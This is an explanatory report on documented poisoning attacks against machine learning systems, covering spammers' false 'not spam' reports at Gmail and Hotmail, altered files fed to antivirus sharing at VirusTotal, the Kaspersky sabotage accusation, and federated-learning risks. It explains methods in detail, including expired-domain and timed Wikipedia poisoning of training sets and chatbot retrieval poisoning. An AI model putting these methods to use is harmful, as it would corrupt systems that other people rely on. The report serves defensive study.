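# Real-world poisoning attacks on machine learning systems: the cases, the attackers' motives and the threat to federated learning

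## What poisoning is and what counts as a real case

Poisoning is an attack in which someone corrupts a machine learning system, or the material it learns from, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Machine learning programs learn from examples. To build a spam filter, for instance, engineers might collect a million emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its guesses agree with the labels. The finished program is called a model. Anyone who can slip false examples into the collection, or change the parameters directly, can influence what the model does.

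According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, security researchers described the first poisoning attacks in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against spam filters. Hundreds of papers followed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that most of this literature assumes an attacker can alter the training data. Documented attacks on systems in use are much scarcer, and accounts of them often mix confirmed attacks with rumours and experiments. The confirmed attacks need to be separated out before anyone can judge what they imply for federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train one model together and each of them could, in principle, corrupt it.

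Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input that it misjudges. NIST gives an example of evasion involving ID.me, which verifies people's identities by face recognition. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a 2.5-million-dollar unemployment fraud.

The 2008 work on spam filters is a simple example of poisoning. Its target was SpamBayes, a public filter that learns from the mail it receives. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) recounts how an attacker can send a single spam message containing every word in the dictionary. Once the filter has learned from that message, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder. Unlike a wig, which helps one man at one check,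 the dictionary message makes the filter less accurate on all later mail, until somebody retrains it without that message.

NIST separates data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Retrieval poisoning is a borderline case that arose with chatbots. Many chatbots search the web or a document store while composing an answer, and a false page planted there can change the answer without changing the model's parameters. NIST's definition for predictive systems would exclude this, because it confines poisoning to the training stage. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), uses a wider definition that includes the "upstream knowledge repositories" that systems draw on. The wider definition is convenient because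 the user gets the same wrong answer whether the falsehood is in a retrieved page or in the parameters, but the two cases need different repairs. A planted page has no effect once the chatbot stops finding it, while a falsehood in the parameters can remain after the page it came from is gone.

### How outsiders reach a learning system

An attacker seldom has to break into a system, because many systems routinely learn from data that strangers supply. A mail service learns from users who press "not spam", so a spammer with enough accounts can teach it to accept spam. Security companies train their detectors partly on shared pools of suspicious samples, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that attackers can submit samples of their choice to one such pool, VirusTotal. Some chatbots have learned from conversation, as Microsoft's Tay did in 2016. Other systems learn from data that devices report,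 such as phone locations or sensor readings. Jagielski and colleagues imagine a medical model that adjusts treatment using data from patients' devices, where false measurements from a few devices would affect predictions for many patients.

Poisoning through web pages is less direct, since the attacker has to plant something where a model builder will later collect it. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to do this reliably. The first exploits large image collections such as LAION-400M, which has some 400 million captioned pictures. These collections circulate as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. An attacker who buys an expired domain can therefore serve a different picture at the old address, where it will be paired with the old caption. The second exploits the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that model builders train on, which start on known dates and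 copy the articles in a predictable order. A vandal who edits an article just before it is copied can get false text into the snapshot permanently, even if volunteers restore the live page minutes later.

Timing matters less for web pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. The page only has to be online and rank well when somebody asks a relevant question.

Employees, contractors and suppliers can reach the training pipeline itself: the stored data, the people who label it, the training code and the finished parameters. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes customers who download a ready-made model from an untrusted source and adapt it, or who pay a third party to do the whole training. A dishonest trainer doesn't have to disguise the false examples, because the customer never sees the training data. The model only has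 to score well enough on the customer's own tests. The last route is the update that a participant sends in federated learning, which is explained below.

### Technical effects and motives

An untargeted attack, such as the dictionary message, makes a model worse in general. Security researchers also call this kind of attack an availability attack, because a filter that blocks everything is useless.

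A targeted attack aims at particular inputs or outputs and leaves the rest alone. Carlini and colleagues simulated one on their own machines. They replaced 1,000 pictures in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the collection, kept the original captions, and trained an image model on the result. They tried to make the model give one chosen picture a specific wrong label, and succeeded 60 per cent of the time. When they tried to make a safety filter classify a harmless picture as obscene, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. A targeted attack can therefore succeed with so little false data that the model's average accuracy would hardly change.

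A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Hershkovitz gives the example of a security camera that classifies anything with a certain small sticker as safe. Without the sticker the camera works normally, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the fault. The attacker must plant the association during training and later show the camera the sticker. NIST says backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

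These terms describe what an attack does to the model, not what the attacker hoped to gain from it, which is the motive. Suppose that a translation service's accuracy drops by ten points after someone floods it with false corrections. A rival company might have done it to win over customers, and would want to keep it secret. A protester might have done it to embarrass the service, and would want press coverage. A disgruntled employee might have wanted only to hurt the employer. The drop in accuracy is the same in all three cases, but the rival will weigh the cost against the profit, the protester will stop once the point has been made, and the employee will lose the means to attack when the company cancels their password.

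A fraud detector that overlooks one kind of payment is far more useful to a fraudster than one that fails everywhere, since the bank would notice a general failure. Hershkovitz tabulates actors and their motives, from states and criminals to hobbyists, but much of the table concerns what such actors could do. On corporate sabotage, he writes that "some firms may attempt to degrade or manipulate a rival's models", but he names no firm that has.

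### Federated learning

Google introduced federated learning to train models on data that stays where it is, for instance on people's phones. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A central server holds the shared model. In each round, it sends the current model to a selection of the participants, known as clients. Each selected client trains the model for a few steps on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it received. The server combines the updates, adds the result to the shared model, and starts the next round. Clients that are too slow or lose their connection drop out of the round.

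The formula for combining the updates is the aggregation rule. The simplest and most common one is an average in which clients with more data count for more:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \Delta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{n_1 + \dots + n_K}$$

Here G is the shared model, t is the round number, K is the number of selected clients, Δ is a client's update, and n is the number of examples the client holds.

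A model with one parameter is enough to show what a dishonest client can do. In this example, the parameter is 2.0 and clients A, B and C hold 100 examples each, so each client has a weight of one third.

| Round | A sends | B sends | C sends | Weighted average | New parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are honest | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| C sends a false update | +0.4 | +0.6 | −4.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
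| C claims to hold 800 examples | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 1.7 |

In the second row, C outweighs two honest clients by sending a large number. In the third row, C's update is no larger than an honest one, but C overstates how much data it trained on, which raises its weight from one third to eight tenths. The server can't check this claim because it never sees the examples. Both attacks are model poisoning. C could also commit data poisoning by training exactly as instructed, but on false examples.

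A server that inspects each update can at least notice the −4.0, but secure aggregation prevents this inspection. It is a cryptographic method that protects clients by letting the server learn only the sum of their updates, since an individual update can reveal something about the data behind it. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 9. With honest updates, A sends 0.4 + 5 + 2 = 7.4, B sends 0.6 − 5 + 9 = 4.6, and C sends 0.5 − 2 − 9 = −10.5. The secret numbers hide the individual updates but cancel in the sum, so the total is still 1.5. If C's update is −4.0 instead of 0.5, the total is −3.0, and the server cannot tell which client was responsible.

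A single malicious client has less influence when there are more clients. Among 1,000 clients of equal weight, C would have to send about −1,500 to do the damage that −4.0 did among three in the example above, and even the total would then look absurd. Cross-device federated learning runs on thousands to billions of consumer devices, mostly phones, and the server picks only a small share of them in each round, so a single malicious phone may also go many rounds without being picked. An attacker can make up for both limits by using fake accounts or devices to pose as many clients, which is called a Sybil attack. Cross-silo federated learning joins up to about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks. A malicious hospital in a group of ten does not need a Sybil attack, but its partners know who it is and may have a contract with it.

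### Four grades of evidence

The best evidence of a real case is the operator's confirmation that its system was attacked in the wild, meaning that someone attacked it for their own ends while it was in use. The operator has the logs and the model, so it can check whether the false material arrived and whether it changed anything. Its account still calls for some caution, because a company whose product has gone wrong would rather blame attackers than its own design.

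An allegation is a claim by anyone else that an attack took place. Often there is good evidence for only part of the story. Cinà and colleagues, for example, list as a real case a group of extremists who labeled pictures of portable ovens with wheels "Jewish baby strollers" in order to poison Google's image search. Their paper cites one news site and gives no statement from Google. The pictures may well have appeared in the results, but that wouldn't establish who put them there, what they intended, or whether any model learned from the pictures.

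In a demonstration on a live system, researchers or journalists carry out the attack on a product that people use. This proves that the product was vulnerable on a given day, but it cannot prove that anyone had exploited the vulnerability maliciously.

Laboratory results come from a copy of a system that the researchers control. They show cause and effect most precisely but are the weakest evidence of what attackers do, because the researchers choose how much the attacker knows and controls. Chen and colleagues argue that idealised tests have often overstated the danger to federated systems. Real attackers also tend to use cruder tools than researchers expect. NIST cites a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector could not classify with confidence. The researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among them, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images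 rather than solving an optimisation problem, as an academic would have done.

Hershkovitz's April 2026 memorandum mixes these grades in a chapter that presents four "real-world" case studies of data poisoning. The attack on Tay is of the best grade because Microsoft confirmed it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, certainly published its propaganda, but the claim that chatbots absorbed it in training is an allegation. The other two are research.

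Carlini and colleagues studied how Wikipedia and LAION could be poisoned, but they contaminated neither. Hershkovitz nevertheless attributes the poisoning of both to "technically sophisticated adversaries", and writes of models that rely on "contaminated training sources". Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia; they estimated from public edit records that 6.5 per cent of English articles were open to poisoning. They did buy expired domains for the image collections, six per collection, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned "not found" for every picture requested. The poisoned pictures existed only on their own machines, so the work combines measurements of live systems with a laboratory result.

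Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack. They searched an older dataset of three million images for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, but it belonged to a domain dealer who answered every request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either. In 2023 they wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, which is hard to reconcile with citing their paper as an example of one.

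The fourth case concerns warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous in the wrong dose. Hershkovitz calls this one a research demonstration, although he lists it under the same heading as the others. He describes "small, targeted changes to biomedical data", but the changes Jagielski and colleagues made were neither small nor targeted. They fitted linear models to a research dataset to predict patients' weekly doses and let a hypothetical attacker supply a fifth of the training data, with an algorithm choosing the false entries that would do the most damage overall. With one type of model, the predicted dose moved by at least 93 per cent for three quarters of the patients and by at least 359 per cent for a tenth of them. With 8 per cent false data, the dose still moved by 75 per cent for half of the patients. Hershkovitz and the paper's own introduction both give the 93 per cent as an average,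 but it comes from a table of quantiles.

Hershkovitz's other source for the case, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller and colleagues, 2020), also reports a simulation, in which 2 per cent of the data was false. Both papers offer a defence, which Hershkovitz omits from his account of the case. Jagielski and colleagues fit the model repeatedly, each time setting aside the entries that fit it worst, which kept the error within 1 per cent of what it had been without poisoning.

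## Spammers who told Gmail that spam was not spam

Like some other mail services, Gmail learns from users who press "not spam". Kumaran (2022), a Gmail product manager, confirmed in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that this feedback is key to the filtering.

Bursztein (2018), a member of Google's anti-abuse team, disclosed in *Attacks against machine learning* that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report masses of spam as "not spam", and that it had counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He calls the technique model skewing, in which an attacker feeds a classifier false labels to shift the line it draws between good and bad content.

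Bursztein did not disclose how many accounts took part, who the groups were or how Google recognised the reports as false. Google has confirmed that spammers attacked its filter, but not what effect they had, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any of the four attempts got more spam into inboxes. Google had a reason to withhold these details, since Bursztein advises developers elsewhere in the post to give attackers as little feedback as possible.

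### How false reports move the boundary

The best public description of how Gmail uses these clicks comes from Mike Hearn, who spent about four and a half years on its abuse team. Hearn (2014), in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, explained that the filter kept a reputation between 0 and 100 for each sending domain, and later for other features of a message, such as the sites it links to. A reputation of 70 meant that Google judged about 30 per cent of the sender's mail to be spam. The score was a moving average of users' clicks and the filter's own verdicts. Clicks counted for much more, so that users could correct the filter's mistakes, but this also gave spammers a reason to fake them. Spammers could sign up for free accounts and mark their own mail as not spam, which Hearn described as a Sybil attack and "not a theoretical problem".

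Gmail's actual classifier is not public, so the following example is only an illustration. Suppose that a simple filter gives each feature of a message a score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of spam reports to good reports (the log-odds):

$$\text{score} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{spam reports}}{\text{good reports}}\right)$$

The filter adds up the scores of the features in a message and sends it to the junk folder if the total is above zero. One feature is a link to a shop that sells fake watches. Users have reported 10,000 messages with this link as spam and 100 as good, so its score is ln(100), or 4.6. The spammer's next message contains the link and some harmless wording that scores −1.0.

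| Situation | Spam reports | Good reports counted | Score of the link | Total for the message | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10,000 | 100 | 4.6 | 3.6 | Junk |
| After 9,900 false "not spam" reports | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | −1.0 | Inbox |
| The same attack, but only 1,000 false reports count | 10,000 | 1,100 | 2.2 | 1.2 | Junk |

The spammer used false reports to move the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail, leaving the message itself unchanged. Every later message with that link is more likely to get through until further training corrects the filter. The attack is targeted because the filter treats mail without the link as it did before.

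Neutralising one feature in one part of Gmail's filter would not necessarily get spam delivered. According to Bursztein, the filter combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier (which, like the example, adds up weighted features), a deep learning classifier and some techniques he kept secret. However, Gmail's designers chose to err on the side of delivery. Bursztein explained in an earlier post, *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* (2016), that they consider a good message lost in the junk folder worse than a spam message in the inbox, because users rarely look through their junk but can delete spam with a swipe. This preference makes it easier for spammers to get a doubtful message through.

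### Countermeasures

Bursztein recommends three defences to other developers but does not specify how Gmail uses them. One is to limit how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data. Suppose the 9,900 false reports came from 100 accounts that filed 99 each. If the developers count at most ten reports per account, 1,000 remain, as in the last row of the table. They could also give each further report from an account less weight than the one before. If the weight halved every time, no account could contribute more than the equivalent of two reports, and the 100 accounts would lower the link's score only to about 3.5.

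The spammer's obvious way around a cap of ten reports per account is to get more accounts. With 990 accounts, all 9,900 reports get through. Hearn noted in 2014 that a Russian shop sold Hotmail accounts for 10 dollars per thousand and Gmail accounts for about 100 dollars per thousand. At those prices, the cap would have raised the spammer's bill for Gmail accounts from about 10 dollars to about 99. The spammer would also have had to send real spam to every account, because Gmail users can only report mail they have received. A cap therefore depends on other measures that make accounts scarce. Hearn's team had worked on this for years and quadrupled the price of a Gmail account by blocking bulk sign-ups. He wrote that raising it further was hard because, at that price, it became profitable to buy SIM cards in bulk and use up their phone numbers on Google's phone checks.

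Developers can also compare each newly trained filter with the one it would replace. They might run the new filter on live mail without acting on its verdicts, try it on a small share of the traffic, or test it on past mail. In the example, the new filter would accept thousands of fake-watch messages that the old one had blocked, and an engineer could investigate before the change reached users. But filters need to change as spam changes, so somebody has to judge whether a difference is suspicious. A patient spammer could also spread the false reports over many months, so that each filter differed little from the last.

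A fixed test set is better at catching gradual change. The developers assemble a collection of known attacks and normal messages, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset, and refuse to launch any filter that fails to classify it accurately. If the collection includes the fake-watch messages, the filter will eventually fail the test, however slowly the spammer has moved it. But the collection contains only what the developers thought to include, so a campaign for a product they have never seen could go unnoticed.

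All of these checks are easier for a mail provider, which can examine each report and the account that sent it, than for a federated learning server that receives only the sum of its clients' updates.

### Cases at other mail services

In June 2010, eight years before Bursztein's post, Microsoft sued over the same trick. The defendants were Boris Mizhen, a Connecticut man who had settled an earlier Microsoft spam suit for 2 million dollars, and several associates and companies. Scarrow (2010), who ran Microsoft's safety services, announced the suit in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*. He alleged that the defendants had opened millions of accounts at Hotmail, Microsoft's free mail service, and hired people to mark spam as legitimate mail.

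Microsoft's complaint is more specific than anything Google has published. According to Online Media Daily's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the company alleged that the fake users moved up to 200,000 of the defendants' messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate of Mizhen's then allegedly contacted Microsoft and argued that the messages could not be spam, because the statistics showed users moving them out of junk. Microsoft accepted this and unblocked the mail. On this account, the false reports misled Microsoft's staff as well as its software, and no automatic limit on training data would have kept the staff from being misled.

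The alleged costs were low. Claburn (2010), in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, reported that one defendant supplied verified accounts for as little as 15 dollars per thousand, while a service called Decaptcher solved the puzzles meant to stop automatic sign-ups for as little as 2 dollars per thousand. Microsoft also alleged that the defendants had enrolled under false pretences in two of its programmes for legitimate bulk senders, which gave them detailed data about their own mail. Someone trying to skew a filter could use such data to check whether the attempt was working.

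These are Microsoft's allegations in a lawsuit, and Mizhen did not respond to Online Media Daily's request for comment. But to make them, Microsoft had to admit that it had unblocked a spammer at the request of the spammer's associate, an embarrassing detail it had little reason to invent. *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (Virus Bulletin, 2010) concluded that developers whose filters learn from users should expect some of those users to be spammers.

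The largest published count comes from *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), which studied four months of users' votes at a large, unnamed web mail service. It found that spammers used bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that the spammers' IP addresses could keep sending for longer. Its detection method, which groups accounts by similarities in their behaviour, flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent. If anything like that number of accounts was involved, capping each account's votes would have achieved little, because a million accounts can do a lot of damage with one vote each. Grouping accounts is more promising, because those controlled by one spammer tend to vote on the same mail.

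Providers have disclosed little since 2018. Kumaran's 2022 explanation of Gmail's filters does not mention false reports. The closest thing to a later disclosure came from GMass, which sells software for sending bulk mail through Gmail. It announced that it would close its "warm-up" service at the end of January 2023. A warm-up service has its customers' accounts exchange automated messages, so that a new sender appears to have willing correspondents before the real campaign begins. GMass's network had more than 80,000 accounts at any given time. The company wrote that Google had threatened to cut off its access to Gmail's programming interface unless it shut the service down, and it described the purpose of such services as fooling Google's systems. Several commenters on the announcement named rival services that were still running.

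Warm-up is less clearly an attack than the Hotmail scheme, because many of its customers are ordinary businesses that would not call themselves spammers. But Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, includes warm-up tools and faked engagement among the usual methods of operations that enable spam. The motive is also the same in both cases, because senders make money only if people see their mail, and corrupting the filter's evidence is cheaper than writing to people who want to hear from them.

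### Reports that punish someone else

Attackers also use false feedback to hurt a third party, by trying to make the system treat good content as abusive. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponisation and counts it as the other main type of data poisoning that Google observed in practice. His most prominent example is from 2017, when a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. He also reproduces a black-market post about how to use Google to take out a competitor, and lists revenge and covering one's tracks as other motives.

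The CNN episode may not count as poisoning, because Bursztein does not explain whether the ratings trained a model or were only averaged. If they were only averaged, the users manipulated a score but did not corrupt a model.

Hearn warned that competitors could file false reports to interfere with each other's mail if it were encrypted so that the provider could not read it. He added that Google already saw this sort of thing in AdWords, its advertising service. The accusations about rivals' antivirus products involve the same motive. At RIPE 64, a conference of network operators, a speaker on Gmail's handling of abuse reports said that reporting mechanisms were "frequently gamed" and that individual reports were useful only in aggregate.

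An attack on someone else is harder to trace than a spammer's attempt to get mail delivered. A sender is a natural suspect when thousands of new accounts vouch for it, but complaints about a sender could come from any of its competitors or enemies, or could be genuine. Bursztein therefore advises developers to check whether complaints are authentic and combine them with other evidence before imposing any penalty. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from abuse arranged it. Google had seen many cases in which attackers bought fake popularity for innocent people's content, either to hide their own content among it or to get those people penalised.

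### The early laboratory study

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* described how to make a spam filter block somebody else's legitimate mail ten years before Bursztein's post. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues published the paper in 2008, and the dictionary message described in the previous section comes from it. They tested the attack on SpamBayes, using a collection of mail based on the archives of the energy company Enron. When attack messages stuffed with common words from internet newsgroups made up 1 per cent of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The researchers assumed that a spammer would do this to make the filter so irritating that the victim switched it off and saw the advertisements again.

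The attack used a conspicuous amount of text. When attack mail made up 2 per cent of the messages, it contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine training mail combined. A few days after the paper appeared online, Mason (2008) sent the SpamBayes mailing list a message titled *interesting paper*, in which he pointed to a similar attack that researchers had described in 2004 and said he had not seen spammers using it.

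The spammers who targeted Hotmail and Gmail labelled spam as good mail, a method that Nelson and colleagues had deliberately left out. Their hypothetical attacker could send mail to the victim but could not control how the victim labelled it, so the filter trained on all the attack mail as spam. They noted that attack mail labelled as good could be more powerful, because it could put spam in the inbox. When a shared filter learns from its users, any attacker with an account can supply that label.

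Their other experiment corresponds to Bursztein's second type of poisoning. They imagined a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving competitors' bids. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees. The filter learns to associate those names with spam and sends the real bids to the junk folder. The researchers picked 20 legitimate messages at random and tried to block each one by adding 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. Even when the attacker guessed only 30 per cent of the words in the target message, the filter reclassified it as "spam" or "unsure" 60 per cent of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed correctly, it misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time.

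Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures how much each incoming message harms the filter. It trains small copies of the filter with and without the message, and discards the message if including it makes the filter much worse at recognising legitimate mail. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam. It could not distinguish the contractor's messages from ordinary spam, because they would harm the filtering of a future bid that nothing in the test mail resembled. Bursztein's golden dataset would not reveal the attack for the same reason, unless its developers had included mail like the competitors' bids.

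## False and altered samples in shared antivirus data

The spammers who targeted Hotmail and Gmail were outsiders who had to open fake accounts or hijack real ones. Antivirus companies, which routinely share information with their competitors, have received false data that may have come from within the industry.

Antivirus companies share data because new malicious programs appear faster than any one company can examine them. According to Reuters, the companies license each other's detection engines, swap samples and send suspicious files to VirusTotal, a Google service that collects data on such files and shares it with the industry.

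One company's verdict can then become another company's signature, a pattern that an antivirus product uses to recognise a malicious file. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) described how Microsoft generated signatures automatically. Its software gathered files from customers and other companies, analysed them, looked up competitors' verdicts and wrote signatures for the files it classified as malicious. A verdict can also become a training label, because developers of malware classifiers rely heavily on VirusTotal for labels (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025).

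Several verdicts are more reliable than one only if the companies reach them independently. Suppose three companies each wrongly flag one clean file in a hundred. If they work independently, all three will flag about one clean file in a million. If two of them copy the first, all three will flag one clean file in a hundred, and a fourth company will still see three verdicts that agree.

### Experiments with harmless files

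In 2009 a German computer magazine tested how much antivirus companies copied each other's detections. According to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, the magazine created a clean file, asked the Moscow antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky Lab, which publishes Securelist, repeated the test for a press tour in January 2010. It created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them to its own product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky Lab conceded that some of these alarms probably came from aggressive heuristics, rules of thumb that flag anything that looks suspicious. It gave no results for the ten files without fake detections, which could have shown how many alarms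 did. ESET, a competitor, objected in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several of the companies had flagged only one or two of the files.

False alarms can also spread when no one deliberately labels a clean file as malicious. Boris Sharov, the chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky Lab's main competitor in Russia, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them.

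The companies had a commercial reason to follow each other's verdicts. Magazines ranked antivirus products by how many malicious files they detected in collections of up to a million. Nobody could check so many files by hand, so testers decided which ones were malicious partly by counting how many scanners flagged them. A product could therefore lose points for correctly passing a clean file that its competitors had flagged. Kaspersky Lab said it had staged the experiment to persuade journalists to order better tests. It later agreed with ESET, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that combined verdicts are a useful starting point for analysis but a misleading substitute for it.

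The 2010 experiment was a demonstration on live systems, and it did customers little harm because nobody needed the files. It didn't show that any model had learned something false, since a company can copy a verdict by adding the file to a list.

### The attack on Microsoft in March 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software started flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility as malicious. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) disclosed that these mistakes affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours and then found that someone had attacked its automated systems the day before, using hundreds of altered clean files.

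The attacker inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus products search for into legitimate programs, in a part of the file that normally holds data such as icons. The attacker then submitted the altered files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Many companies flagged the files and shared them further. Microsoft's software classified them as disguised malware and generated a signature, but it based the signature on the clean code in the file instead of the inserted fragment. It also used a type of signature meant to catch similar files. The signature therefore matched the genuine software on customers' computers. A partner company that had copied the signature raised the same false alarm.

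Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 of these files between 6 March and 12 April. From 29 April they saw about 2,000 junk files, apparently meant to exploit a different flaw. Some of Microsoft's signatures relied on a weak checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents that two different files could share. An attacker could therefore make a junk file whose signature also matched a legitimate program, and one of the junk files nearly caused such a false alarm. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the attacker was probing for weaknesses, and warned that the attacker might next cause a false alarm against a chosen program. They searched three months of records for such an attack and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

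Jia and Batchelder wrote that the files had "poisoned" Microsoft's systems. Microsoft confirmed this real-world attack and disclosed its effect on customers, which Google did not do for the attacks on Gmail. It is less clear whether Microsoft's software counts as a learning system. The software derived new rules from examples, and the false examples changed how it treated other files. But Microsoft described a process that combined analysis, reputation data and patterns written by people, not a statistical model whose parameters the attacker had shifted.

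The same kind of attack can reach a trained model if its developers take their labels from antivirus products. Lan and colleagues demonstrated this in the laboratory by inserting small malicious patterns into harmless apps. Antivirus engines flagged the apps, and the false labels then poisoned classifiers that learned from them. By 2018 Microsoft was using trained models in its antivirus product, and Parikh (2018) cited the 2013 attacks in a talk on how to protect those models, *Protecting the Protector Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*.

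### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the company of secretly sabotaging its competitors. They said its researchers spent weeks or months at a time working out how rival products detected malware. The researchers would then, they said, insert bad code into a copy of an important, widely used program and send the altered copy anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals would flag the original as well. According to the former employees, the company did this on and off for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013, and its targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

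The former employees said the company acted partly to gain market share and partly because Eugene Kaspersky, its co-founder, wanted to punish smaller firms for copying its detections. "Eugene considered this stealing", one of them said. They said the company chose Microsoft partly because many smaller companies followed Microsoft's verdicts. Hershkovitz named no example of corporate sabotage, and this accusation comes close to one, although it concerns signatures more than models.

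A spammer is content if nobody notices that the filter has changed, but a company with this motive needs customers to notice that their printer has stopped working and blame the antivirus product. The attacker must therefore make the damage visible while hiding who caused it. One of the former employees acknowledged that the customers suffer too. The false complaints that Bursztein saw at Google also hurt a third party, but they make the victim look abusive instead of making its product fail.

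In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "complete nonsense" and wrote that his company had been a victim of the same attack. Kaspersky Lab (2015) described the 2010 test, which it had made public itself, as a one-time experiment with harmless files.

Several companies had evidently received altered files:

| Company | What it reported | When | Whom it suspected |
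|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 300 altered clean files and 2,000 junk files; three false detections | March to October 2013 | Nobody; Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit |
| AVG | Waves of bad samples, usually four a year | About four years, until early 2013 | Nobody named |
| Avast | Altered network drivers in many language versions | No dates given | Well-equipped malware writers who "wanted to have some fun" |
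| Kaspersky Lab | Several dozen altered copies of Steam, Mail.ru and QQ software; false detections | 2012 and 2013 | An "unknown third party" |

These reports are consistent with the accusation but do little to confirm it. AVG's former technology chief described the waves to Reuters in April, four months before the story appeared, and his dates match the alleged peak. But Microsoft had presented the method at an industry conference in 2013, so by 2015 someone who had not taken part could have described it accurately. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters wrote that it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the attack on Microsoft.

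Two weeks later Reuters quoted emails it had seen and attributed to Eugene Kaspersky, in a story The Moscow Times ran as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*. In July 2009 he allegedly wrote of AVG that he increasingly felt "the desire to smack them with their falses", meaning false alarms. In October he allegedly added that the company would definitely use "rubbing out", and that the method had already worked against a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003.

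A former employee identified the Chinese competitor as Jiangmin, then one of the country's largest antivirus companies. A Chinese expert who had worked with both companies told Reuters that Jiangmin copied Kaspersky Lab's detections, and that Kaspersky Lab had faked some of them to cause trouble on the computers of Jiangmin's customers. By this account, the false labels carried Kaspersky Lab's name, as in the 2010 experiment, and harmed only companies that copied them. Jiangmin's general manager declined to comment.

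If the emails are authentic, they are strong evidence of motive and of a willingness to sabotage competitors, but they do not confirm that anyone attacked AVG. Kaspersky Lab said the emails "may not be legitimate" and came from sources with a hidden agenda. It also said it had received altered files, but declined to give Reuters copies, which would have helped others check whether it had been a victim.

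Sharov, who had no obvious reason to protect his main Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity that he questioned the timing of the anonymous accusations, given the tension between Russia and the United States. He also doubted the attack itself, arguing that a company that analyses every file itself cannot be fooled this way. Microsoft's experience counts against this argument, because its software analysed the files and still misclassified them. Some documents support the accusation, but it remains unproven, and nobody has proven who carried out the attacks that the other companies described.

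### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

In 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They found that someone had submitted many samples from that family to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as "VirusTotal Poisoning".

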